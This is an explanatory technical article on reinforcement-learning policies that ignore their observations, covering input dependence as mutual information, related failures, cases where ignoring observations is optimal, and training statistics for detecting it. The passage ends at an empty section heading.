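# When a learned policy ignores its observations: input-insensitive behaviour in reinforcement learning and how to detect it

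## What does it mean for a policy to ignore its observations?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The program learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in an observation (a game screen, a set of sensor readings, a written prompt) and assigns a probability to each available action.

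An input-insensitive policy is one whose output hardly changes with the observation, even though the observation carries information that would help it score. Ignoring an irrelevant observation does not count, because it is not a fault. Researchers have found input-insensitive policies in small networks that play video games and in language models that write out their reasoning before they act. The fault is easy to overlook because training charts usually track the average score and the randomness of the actions, and both can stay level while a policy stops responding to its input.

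### Agents, rewards and training

In the basic loop described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent's policy turns its internal state into an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the agent uses that observation to update its internal state. The internal state matters because a single observation may leave out a lot. In the simplest case, the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, and researchers call it the state. For a language model, the observation is all the text so far, including the prompt and any tool outputs, and each action is a token, which is a word or part of one.

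The environment also gives the agent rewards, and the return is their sum from a given moment to the end of the episode (many algorithms give later rewards less weight). The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. Many algorithms train a second network, called the value network or critic, to estimate this value. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the return the agent actually got gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

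Policy-gradient methods use the advantage to train the network. For each action in a batch of experience, they compute the change in the network's weights that would make the action more probable, multiply that change by the advantage, and average the results over the batch. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

A large step of this kind can ruin a policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch for several updates but limits the incentive to change the policy. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1, typically 0.2, in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no gain in that objective. On seven simulated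 robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit. Many versions also add an entropy bonus, a small term in the objective that favours more random actions.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), adapts PPO to language models by removing the critic, which would be about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the DeepSeekMath training run) and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question.

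Neither method rewards a policy for responding to its observations. A policy learns to respond only because the best action differs between situations. Suppose an agent sees a red or a green lamp, each half the time, and earns a point for pressing left on red or right on green. While it still presses at random, pressing left has a positive advantage on red and a negative one on green. If the network represents the two colours differently, the updates can teach it to respond differently to each. If it represents them identically, the updates change the same weights and cancel out, and the agent keeps averaging half a point per round.

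The entropy bonus doesn't help here because it rewards randomness after each observation separately. A policy that responds to every lamp with a coin flip receives the largest possible bonus.

### Input dependence as a quantity

Information theory provides a measure of how much a policy responds to its observations. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

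Write O for the observation and A for the action. Then

H(A) = I(O;A) + H(A|O).

The left-hand side, H(A), is the marginal entropy, which measures how varied the actions are across all observations pooled together. H(A|O) is the conditional entropy, which measures how varied the actions are for one fixed observation, averaged over observations. The difference between the two is I(O;A), the mutual information between observation and action, or input dependence. It is the part of the variety that the observations account for. It also measures how much an onlooker who sees only the button presses could learn about the lamp.

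The lamp game has few enough parts to work out by hand. All entropies below are in bits.

| Policy | Chance of pressing left on red / on green | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Input dependence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect match | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy match | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Biased coin | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.5 |
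| Always left | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After any one lamp, the noisy match and the biased coin each press their preferred button nine times in ten, so their conditional entropies are identical. Only the noisy match changes its preference with the colour, but conditional entropy alone cannot show this difference. Marginal entropy alone likewise cannot distinguish the coin flip from the perfect match, because both press each button half the time overall, even though only the perfect match's choice depends on the lamp's colour.

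Equivalently, input dependence is the average of log π(a|s) − log p(a), where π(a|s) is the probability of an action in the present state and p(a) is its frequency across all states. Wu and Sims (2026) use this formula in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* and call the quantity policy complexity. For the noisy match, a correct press contributes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits and a wrong one contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.531 bits, as in the table. When a policy is deterministic, the conditional entropy is zero, so input dependence equals the marginal entropy of the actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this shortcut, counting how often each action occurs over 50 episodes.

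### Four regimes

Conditional entropy and input dependence can each be high or low, which makes four combinations. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes these combinations for the reasoning text of language-model agents. The names in quotation marks come from that paper.

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High conditional entropy | Varied output for each input, and different output for different inputs ("diverse reasoning") | Varied output for each input, but the same mixture for all of them ("template collapse") |
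| Low conditional entropy | One settled output per input, which changes with the input ("compressed reasoning") | The same settled output for every input ("low-entropy collapse") |

No agent in the lamp game can fall in the top left cell, because two buttons allow at most 1 bit of marginal entropy, which is the sum of conditional entropy and input dependence. With four buttons, an agent can reach that cell by picking at random between two of them on red and between the other two on green, which gives 1 bit of conditional entropy and 1 bit of input dependence. A language model has far more possible outputs, so its responses to each prompt can vary widely whether or not they depend on the prompt.

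A constant policy has the same action distribution for every observation, so it always falls in the right-hand column, whatever its conditional entropy. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which two of the players follow the hand-written rules "always cooperate" and "always defect". Both show exactly 0 bits of input dependence over 100 runs. Small networks that evolved in the same game came close to being constant. They cooperated in 0.3% of rounds, so their actions had only about 0.030 bits of entropy, which is an upper limit on their input dependence.

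The random extreme also occurs. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and on the game Phoenix they found a policy with high entropy and no variation between states. All the units in its last hidden layer had gone dead, giving the same null output for every screen. The policy's output therefore depended only on a constant bias term, and the agent chose its moves almost uniformly at random. Moalla and colleagues point out that a policy with high average entropy may be uncertain in different ways in different states, or may repeat a single uncertain distribution everywhere, as this one did.

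### Related failures

Loss of input dependence is most often confused with entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a substantial fall in a language model's entropy during training, to a very low level, as probability concentrates on a few tokens. This is conditional entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token given a particular preceding text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a logged case in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps while it stopped exploring. This is a problem for further learning, but the entropy curve does not show whether the agent settled on a suitable search for each question or a single search for all of them. In the lamp game, the policy that matches the lamp perfectly has zero conditional entropy, yet it responds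 fully to its observations.

Keeping entropy from getting too low or too high also doesn't ensure that a policy uses its observations. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) contrasts entropy collapse with "entropy explosion", where a policy becomes so random that noise swamps the learning signal, and recommends a stable range in between. But a policy that ignores its observations and chooses actions by flipping a biased coin can have an entropy in the middle of any such range. Entropy isn't a reliable guide to performance either. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and correlated its entropy with its average score over 64 attempts. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, so lower entropy went with better results on coding and worse results on instruction following.

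Loss of plasticity also differs from ignoring observations, because it concerns what a network can still learn rather than how it behaves now. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much worse an existing network ends up than a freshly initialized one when both are trained on the same new task. Either can occur without the other. A fresh network has lost no plasticity by this definition, though it may respond to nothing yet, and an old network may keep using its observations long after it has become hard to retrain. The two also occur together, as in the Phoenix runs, where the network's ability to fit new targets deteriorated sharply at around the time its representation collapsed, and did not recover.

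Finally, poor performance can resemble ignoring observations but does not imply it. The reversed policy in the table never scores, yet it has the highest possible input dependence. It responds to the lamp but applies the rule backwards, so it needs quite different treatment from a policy that cannot see the lamp.

In tasks that call for state information, reward and input dependence tend to rise and fall together. Wu and Sims trained agents in two small grid worlds with deadly squares, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, and penalised them in proportion to their input dependence. Across a wide range of penalty strengths, averaged over 50 random seeds, agents with lower input dependence earned less reward in both worlds. But agents in these worlds are punished for a careless step near a hole or a cliff, and the experiment used the penalty to impose lower dependence. The result therefore shows how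 much reward agents lose by ignoring the state in tasks where the state matters.

A policy that ignores its observations can lose very little return when one situation is much more common than the others. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) built a grid world with two possible goals, where a short detour reveals which one holds the reward. A policy that ignored this clue and always headed for the same goal earned a high return when that goal was right 90% of the time. When Galozy reversed the odds without retraining, that policy's return fell sharply, while the return of a policy that used the clue held steady.

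Such a shortcut limits how well a policy can do in the worst case. If a policy behaves identically in two situations that need different actions, the probabilities it gives to the two correct actions add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2. If a wrong action lowers the return by at least Δ, the policy falls short of the best possible return by at least Δ/2 under the least favourable mix of situations. Galozy proves a version of this for policies that distinguish the situations slightly. Ordinary training scores don't reveal the shortfall, because they reflect the mix the agent trained on.

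### Three complications

#### The value depends on which observations turn up

Input dependence is an average over the observations an agent meets, which depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. If the lamp in the perfect-match example is red 99% of the time, input dependence drops from 1 bit to 0.081 bits, even though the policy is unchanged, because the observation is almost always the same.

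Papadopoulos and Psannis report the same effect in a public goods game, in which each player decides every round whether to contribute and sees only how many contributed the round before. One player followed a fixed rule, a form of tit-for-tat based on what the majority had done. Over 100 runs, its input dependence ranged from 0.004 to 1.000 bits because changes in the other players' behaviour changed the input the rule received.

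Two more players learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Their averages were about 0.62 bits, but results varied widely between runs with identical code and settings. Of the 100 runs, 66 ended above 0.6 bits and 16 below 0.3. Papadopoulos and Psannis describe those 16 as close to independent of the signal, and conclude that a figure from one run describes only that run. The 16 low scores also call for some caution because, as the tit-for-tat player shows, a learner that responds to the signal would still score low in a run where the signal barely changed. Calling a policy input-insensitive requires a low value on observations that vary and matter.

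Pooling data from many moments in time can produce the opposite error. Suppose the lamp alternates between red and green, and an open-loop policy, which follows a schedule and never consults the lamp, alternates between left and right. Over the whole log, the presses match the lamp perfectly and I(O;A) is 1 bit. Papadopoulos and Psannis found a less exact version of this when they applied a standard test for directed influence to the full training histories of pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. In the public goods game, the test detected influence in all 2,000 pairs, because every agent explored less as training went on, so any two histories shared a trend. Plain mutual information gave the same rates.

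#### A policy may use one input channel and ignore another

A robot may steer competently by its camera and disregard the instruction it has received, and a model may answer from the question without using the attached image. The total can then look healthy. For two channels it splits as

I(O₁,O₂;A) = I(O₁;A) + I(O₂;A|O₁),

where the last term is what the second channel adds once the first is known. If the second channel goes unused, that term is zero however large the total.

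Measuring each channel alone, without conditioning on the others, can miss an input that the policy uses. Suppose the agent should press left when two lamps match and right when they differ, and the lamps are independent and equally often red or green. An agent that plays perfectly uses both lamps, yet neither lamp alone carries any information about the press. Each lamp provides the full bit only when the other is held fixed. Galozy's measure likewise holds the current observation fixed, varies only what the agent learned earlier from the clue, and takes the difference between the two resulting action distributions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The policy that used the clue scored 2 and the shortcut policy scored 0, although both could find their way to a goal.

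#### A policy may never have been responsive

"Collapse" implies that the policy once depended on its input, but many learners begin with no such dependence. In Wu and Sims's algorithm, every action starts with an estimated value of zero, so the agent's first choices are uniformly random in every square of the grid. If training then fails, the policy may go from choosing at random to settling on the same behaviour everywhere, without ever having used the observation. A low measure of input dependence at the end of training is consistent with either history. The final figures for the 16 low runs in the public goods game therefore don't show whether the learners had once followed the signal and stopped.

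Only measurements from earlier in training can show whether a policy lost its dependence on an observation or never had one. Galozy's second experiment includes such measurements. He first trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, with both hidden situations equally common, and they learned to act on the clue. He then continued training with one situation making up 98% of cases. The return on that situation stayed stable while the policies' behaviour differed less and less between the two, so the policies lost a dependence they once had.

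## When is ignoring the observations the best policy?

Ignoring the observations is sometimes the best an agent can do, or close to it. How much an agent loses by ignoring them depends on the value of observing, which is the best return achievable with the observations minus the best return achievable without them. A policy without observations can still vary its actions over time or choose them at random, but it cannot adjust them to what happens in the environment.

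For a task with a single decision, where r(O,a) is the reward for action a after observation O, the value of observing is

E[max r(O,a)] − max E[r(O,a)],

with both maxima taken over actions. The first term picks the best action after each observation, and the second picks one action to use after all of them. In the lamp game the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per round. If the lamp is red 99% of the time, it falls to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and an agent that always presses left loses almost nothing.

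Input-insensitivity is a fault only where the value of observing is large. That value can't be negative, because an agent that receives observations can ignore them. It is hard to measure, because nobody knows the best possible return in most tasks, with or without observations. Researchers instead compare a trained policy that uses observations with a blind one that doesn't, and each policy's score is only a lower bound on the best possible return. The comparison can underestimate the value of observing if the first policy is badly trained, or overestimate it if the blind policy is badly tuned.

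### Variables an agent can do without

Suppose we add a blue lamp to the lamp game, and a round's points double when it is lit. The lamp has a large effect on the return, but the best button is the same whether it is on or off, so an agent can ignore it without lowering its return.

Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls such a variable relatively ignorable. The formal definition concerns the expected value of an estimate, but the worked examples use a simpler condition: in each situation the agent can see, the same action is best for every value of the hidden variable. A policy that takes that action in each situation then does as well as a fully informed one, so observing the variable has no value. In Bleile's medical example, a doctor can ignore a genetic marker that speeds up a disease but doesn't change which treatment works best, but not one that determines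 whether chemotherapy or immunotherapy is better.

Bleile tested the condition in a two-by-two grid. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 5 for entering a trap and lost 0.1 for each step. It saw its position but not a second variable, the mode, which was either 0 or 1. In one version, the mode had no effect, and the best first move was always to the right. In the other, mode 1 reversed every action, so the agent had to choose left to move right. After 1,000 episodes of Q-learning, the average return was 9.79 in the first version and 7.06 in the second.

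An agent that saw the mode could reverse its choices when necessary and do as well in the second version as in the first. The difference of about 2.7 points is a rough estimate of how much seeing the mode would help an agent without memory. An agent with memory might need the information less, because if the mode stays fixed for an episode, the result of the first move reveals it. The experiment is an easy test of the condition, since the ignorable mode had no effect. A mode that changed the rewards without changing the best action, like the blue lamp, would have been a harder test.

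### Memorised games

Observing has no value when a task always starts in the same state and every action has only one possible outcome. The best policy then produces a single sequence of actions, and an agent that replays that sequence without using its observations gets the same return.

Atari 2600 games came close to this ideal for years because early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the platform researchers use to train agents on them, were deterministic in almost all games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the sequences of actions and screens it has encountered, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game the actions determine the screens, so the Brute is in effect replaying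 a memorised list of moves. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then has a 0.3% chance (0.75 to the power 20) of running exactly on time, whereas an agent that responds to what is on the screen can adjust after a repeated action.

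The table compares the Brute with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play from the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training on 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
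| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11% and improved slightly on two games. A third method, which learns from hand-designed image features, lost between 1% and 19%. The deterministic columns also show that a good blind policy can exist but be hard to find. Freeway also had a perfect sequence of moves, but the Brute scored 1.1 there against DQN's 32.2.

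Some researchers tried simpler remedies, starting each episode with a random number of idle steps or at a random point from a human player's game. The game was still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones does break memorised sequences, but it can also make a careful policy fail. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid.

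Other researchers took up sticky actions quickly. *Dopamine* (2018) describes a software framework for reinforcement learning that turns them on by default. In the paper's tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger successor, Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses them at the same 0.25 setting in all its experiments.

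### Walking without feedback

Walking seems to require constant feedback, but on simple simulated terrain a robot can get a long way on rhythm alone. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint of a simulated robot its own oscillator. At time t, the target position of joint i is

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ sets the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, and all joints share these two speeds. The whole motion can be computed before the robot takes a step. A search algorithm tunes the parameters, about a dozen in all, using only the total return of each episode.

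Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and augmented random search (ARS) on five standard tasks. SAC and DDPG train neural networks, while ARS trains a simple linear policy. Each algorithm had one million time steps and ten random seeds. The last column shows the oscillators' results with three times that budget.

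| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

(PPO's figures for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the error margin, so one of them may be a copying slip.)

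On Swimmer, the oscillators beat every algorithm that received observations. An agent with both sensors and a clock could have copied the oscillators, so these algorithms scored lower because of what they failed to learn, not because observations were harmful. On the other four tasks, SAC scored 2 to 4.5 times as high as the oscillators on the same budget, which suggests that feedback helps considerably there. But tripling the search budget raised the oscillators' scores by at least 65% on all four, so part of the gap came from poor tuning.

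The oscillators also relied on a low-level controller, which reads each joint's actual position and speed to turn the target position into a motor torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. The robot as a whole therefore uses feedback even though the policy is open-loop.

The main weakness of walking on a fixed schedule is that the robot can't react to being pushed. The oscillators' performance fell when Raffin and colleagues applied random shoves of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode. The oscillators can't recover from a fall either. Faulty sensors made no difference to them but quickly degraded SAC. SAC held up much better after training with noise on the affected sensor, because it had learned to ignore that sensor. This was the correct behaviour, since the sensor wasn't essential for good results on these tasks.

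The oscillators outperformed SAC on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. This comparison provides little evidence about the value of sensing, though, because Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to its rapid, jerky commands.

A robot may need only a few of its sensors. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot with nine kinds of feedback, 64 numbers in all, and estimated how strongly each number affected the actions. Four kinds accounted for about 80% of the total effect: joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocity. The other five, including joint torques and foot contacts,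 accounted for the rest.

Such a ranking shows what a trained network uses, which may differ from what the task requires. Retraining gives stronger evidence of what the task requires. Yu and colleagues trained policies on only the four key kinds of feedback, and these performed about as well as policies with all nine, so the other five added little once the four were present. When key feedback was missing, performance or the rate of successful learning dropped sharply.

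The most useful feedback also changed with the situation. The direction of gravity mattered most while the robot was righting itself after a fall, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing. In steady trotting, the most useful signal alternated between joint positions and forward velocity within each stride. A fixed rhythm can be enough for a robot that starts on its feet and is never pushed, but a robot that may start on its back needs to sense the direction of gravity.

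### Observations that help only during learning

The value of observing compares finished policies, so it leaves out any help that observations give during training. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, found that this help can be large. Their agent rotated a cylinder in a tank of flowing water to either increase or decrease the drag on it. In every run the agent received the measured drag, its own last command and the motor's speed. In half of the runs it also received a detailed real-time map of the flow behind the cylinder. They did ten runs for each combination of goal and observations, each with 60 one-minute episodes.

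| | Maximising drag | Minimising drag |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the flow map | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Trained without the flow map | +1.8% | −31.4% |
| Recorded actions, replayed blind | +23.2% | −32.1% |
| Best simple sine-wave rotation | +26.6% | −29.7% |

Without the flow map, the agent still learned to reduce drag, though more slowly and less consistently, but no run learned to increase it substantially. Even so, maximising drag does not require watching the flow, as the last two rows show. When Terpin and D'Andrea replayed the actions of agents trained with the map as fixed sequences, without observations, most of the gain remained. A plain sine wave did slightly better than the trained agent. Under these conditions, the map was worth little to a finished policy in either task, but it was decisive for learning a policy that maximised drag.

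Terpin and D'Andrea attribute the difference to how drag responds to rotation. In 94% of the trajectories they analysed, drag fell at first, including most of those in which it later rose and stayed high. Early attempts therefore tend to be rewarded when an agent is trying to reduce drag and penalised when it is trying to increase it. This explanation fits the data, but the experiments don't show how the map helps an agent get past the early drop.

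The replays also had an advantage over ordinary use. The water settled for a minute before each trial, so conditions were nearly the same as when the agent first chose the actions. Terpin and D'Andrea did not test replays under disturbances, where experience with shoved robots and sticky actions suggests that feedback would matter more.

### When information has a price

So far observations have been free, and an agent could do no better than break even by ignoring them. If using an observation costs something, ignoring it can be strictly better. Economists call the study of such choices rational inattention. In the standard model, which the penalty in Wu and Sims's grid worlds resembles, an agent maximises

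E[reward] − λ·I(O;A),

where λ is the price of information. The calculation below measures information in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

Suppose one observation occurs with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and an action that matches the observation earns 1 point. A constant policy that always matches the common observation earns 0.8 on average and incurs no penalty. A policy that always matches the actual observation earns 1, but its input dependence is 0.5 nats, so it beats the constant policy only when λ is below 0.4. A policy that responds imperfectly to the observation can still beat the constant policy at higher values of λ.

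To find the best policy at each price, let q be the overall probability of choosing the action that matches the common observation, and let k = e^(1/λ). Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its overall frequency times e^(reward/λ). Here that gives

P(match | common) = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

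P(match | rare) = (1 − q)k / ((1 − q)k + q).

Matějka and McKay also showed that substituting these probabilities back into the objective leaves a function of the overall frequencies alone:

F(q) = λ[0.8 ln(qk + 1 − q) + 0.2 ln((1 − q)k + q)].

This function is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as q grows. The constant policy, q = 1, is therefore the best one exactly when the slope there is not negative:

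F′(1) = λ(k − 1)(0.8/k − 0.2) ≥ 0.

Since k is greater than 1, this requires k ≤ 4, or

λ ≥ 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.72.

The threshold is a penalty of half a point per bit. At or above it, the agent does best by ignoring an observation that would let it score perfectly.

| Price λ (per nat) | Matches when common | Matches when rare | Input dependence (nats) | Reward before the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
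| 0.25 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 0.410 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 46.7% | 0.135 | 0.881 |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 4.4% | 0.009 | 0.807 |
| 0.72 or more | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.800 |

The reward falls only slightly, from 0.807 to 0.8, as the last of the input dependence disappears, and then stays at 0.8 however high the penalty goes. A reward of 0.8 also doesn't prove that a policy is constant, because an agent that matches each observation 80% of the time gets the same reward with an input dependence of 0.126 nats.

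The 4 in the threshold is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. If the common observation has probability p, the threshold becomes 1/ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls to 0.22 when p is 0.99. If the two observations are equally common, there is no threshold, and the agent uses some information at any finite penalty per unit. As Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the penalty per unit by that constant, so with 2 points for a match the threshold doubles to 1.44.

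An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't produce this result. With a bonus of λ per nat, the best policy takes the matching action with probability k/(1 + k) after either observation. This probability approaches 1/2 as λ grows, but at any finite λ the agent still favours the matching action.

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalises agents for the information they take in from observations. The agent compresses each observation into a short internal code and chooses its action from the code alone. A second network predicts the next code from the current code and action, and the penalty applies only to information that this prediction did not supply. The penalty therefore covers the information the agent takes in over a whole sequence, whereas I(O;A) covers a single decision. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight of the penalty to keep the penalised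 information within a fixed limit.

Limited to 0.3 bits per observation, the agent earned a return of 3,562 on a simulated walking task. With the same limit, the strongest alternative compression method earned 1,978, and simpler methods earned about 530. On another task, in which a simulated cheetah runs, the agent took more bits from the observations that did most to raise its future return.

Agents penalised for taking in information also learned to avoid situations that require close attention, which reduced the value of observing. In a driving simulation, they overtook fewer cars as the limit on information tightened. In a version without overtaking, a tightly limited agent stayed more than 30 metres behind the car ahead, since being within 15 metres of another car would have required more information per observation.

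Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return such an agent loses if it stops observing and relies on its own predictions. If it uses C nats of information per episode, its return falls by at most R√(C/2), where R is the largest possible return. This bound is useful only for very small C, because it reaches R at 2 nats, and an agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 nats after about ten observations. The loss is also measured from the agent's own return with observations, rather than from the return of the best possible policy. The constant policy in the example above has C = 0 and loses nothing when the observations are removed, but it earns 0.2 points less than a policy that uses them fully.

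## Which measurements reveal it during training?

The usual training curves don't reveal input-insensitivity because they average over observations. An average score can hide failures in rare situations, and average entropy can stay high when the policy outputs the same action distribution for every observation, as in the Phoenix runs of Moalla and colleagues.

A direct measurement must compare the policy's outputs for different observations before averaging anything. Indirect measurements rely on signs inside the network that it is losing the ability to distinguish observations.

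### Comparing action probabilities

The simplest direct statistic is the variance of the action probabilities across states, or policy variance, which Moalla and colleagues logged for their PPO agents. For a policy with a fixed list of actions, a standard way to compute it is:

1. Take a batch of N observations and record the probability the policy gives to every action after each one.
2. Average these probabilities over the batch. The result is the average policy, π̄.
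3. For each action, average the squared differences between π(a|oᵢ) and π̄(a), then add up the results for all actions.

V = Σₐ (1/N) Σᵢ (π(a|oᵢ) − π̄(a))²

V is zero only if the policy gives the same action distribution for every observation in the batch. With K actions, V is at most 1 − 1/K. In the lamp game, it is 0 for the coin flip and the biased coin, 0.32 for the noisy match, and 0.5, the maximum, for the perfect match.

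The second statistic replaces the squared difference with a divergence from information theory:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|oᵢ) log [π(a|oᵢ) / π̄(a)]

D is the input dependence I(O;A), calculated over the batch rather than over all the observations the agent might meet. It equals the marginal entropy, which is the entropy of π̄, minus the conditional entropy. Most training code already logs the conditional entropy, so computing D requires only the entropy of π̄ in addition.

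D responds more strongly than V to rare actions. Suppose a driving policy brakes with probability 0.02 when an obstacle is present and never brakes otherwise, and obstacles are present half the time. V is then 0.0002, or 0.04% of its maximum for two actions, while D is 0.01 bits, or 1% of its maximum. D is therefore less likely to be rounded to zero.

Both statistics use the policy's action probabilities. Estimating the statistics from counts of which action followed which observation works poorly when observations rarely repeat, as with game screens. If every screen in the log is unique, each has one recorded action, so the actions look perfectly predictable from the screens. A policy that ignores the screen and picks between two actions by a fair coin flip would then appear to have 1 bit of input dependence.

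The estimate of D has a smaller error in the opposite direction, because a small batch may not contain enough variety. With two observations per batch in the lamp game, both lamps have the same colour half the time. D is then 0 even for the perfect match, so its average over many batches is 0.5 bits instead of 1. Larger batches reduce the error only if they contain different situations, and neighbouring steps in a game look much alike. In the Atari experiments of Moalla and colleagues, each batch of 1,024 observations contained 128 steps from each of eight games running in parallel.

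Policy variance computed on the batch that the current policy has just collected can fall merely because the agent gets stuck in one part of a game. Computing the same statistic on a fixed set of saved observations helps distinguish this case from a real loss of input dependence. The weakness of a saved set is that a skilled agent may no longer visit the states in it.

Many policies begin training unresponsive to their observations, so a low initial value is not a concern. A curve that never rises, or that rises and then falls, suggests a problem.

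### Continuous actions

A robot's policy usually outputs a mean and a spread for each motor command and draws the command from a bell curve. The variance of the means across states is easy to log, but it has no fixed maximum and is hard to interpret without the spread. If the means vary across states with a standard deviation of 1, the command carries a lot of information about the state when the spread around each mean is 0.1, and almost none when it is 10.

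When the spread σ is the same in every state and the means have standard deviation s, the input dependence of one command is at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits.

The bound holds because the normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. In the example, it is 3.33 bits for a spread of 0.1 and 0.007 bits for a spread of 10. A tiny bound shows that the policy ignored the observations in the batch, whereas a large one shows only that it could have used them.

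An estimate by sampling also works when the spread varies with the state. Draw one action aᵢ after each observation oᵢ, compute

log π(aᵢ|oᵢ) − log [(1/N) Σⱼ π(aᵢ|oⱼ)],

and average over the batch. The first term measures how likely the action was given its own observation, and the second how likely it was given a random observation from the batch.

The design of the policy affects what these statistics can detect. Many implementations learn a single spread for all states, but Moalla and colleagues let both the mean and the spread depend on the state, because a shared spread would not reflect changes in what the network represents. They report that, for their simulated robots with one common type of network, policy variance could either drop or explode. A monitor that flags only low variance would therefore miss some abnormal runs.

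### Cross-scoring for reasoning text

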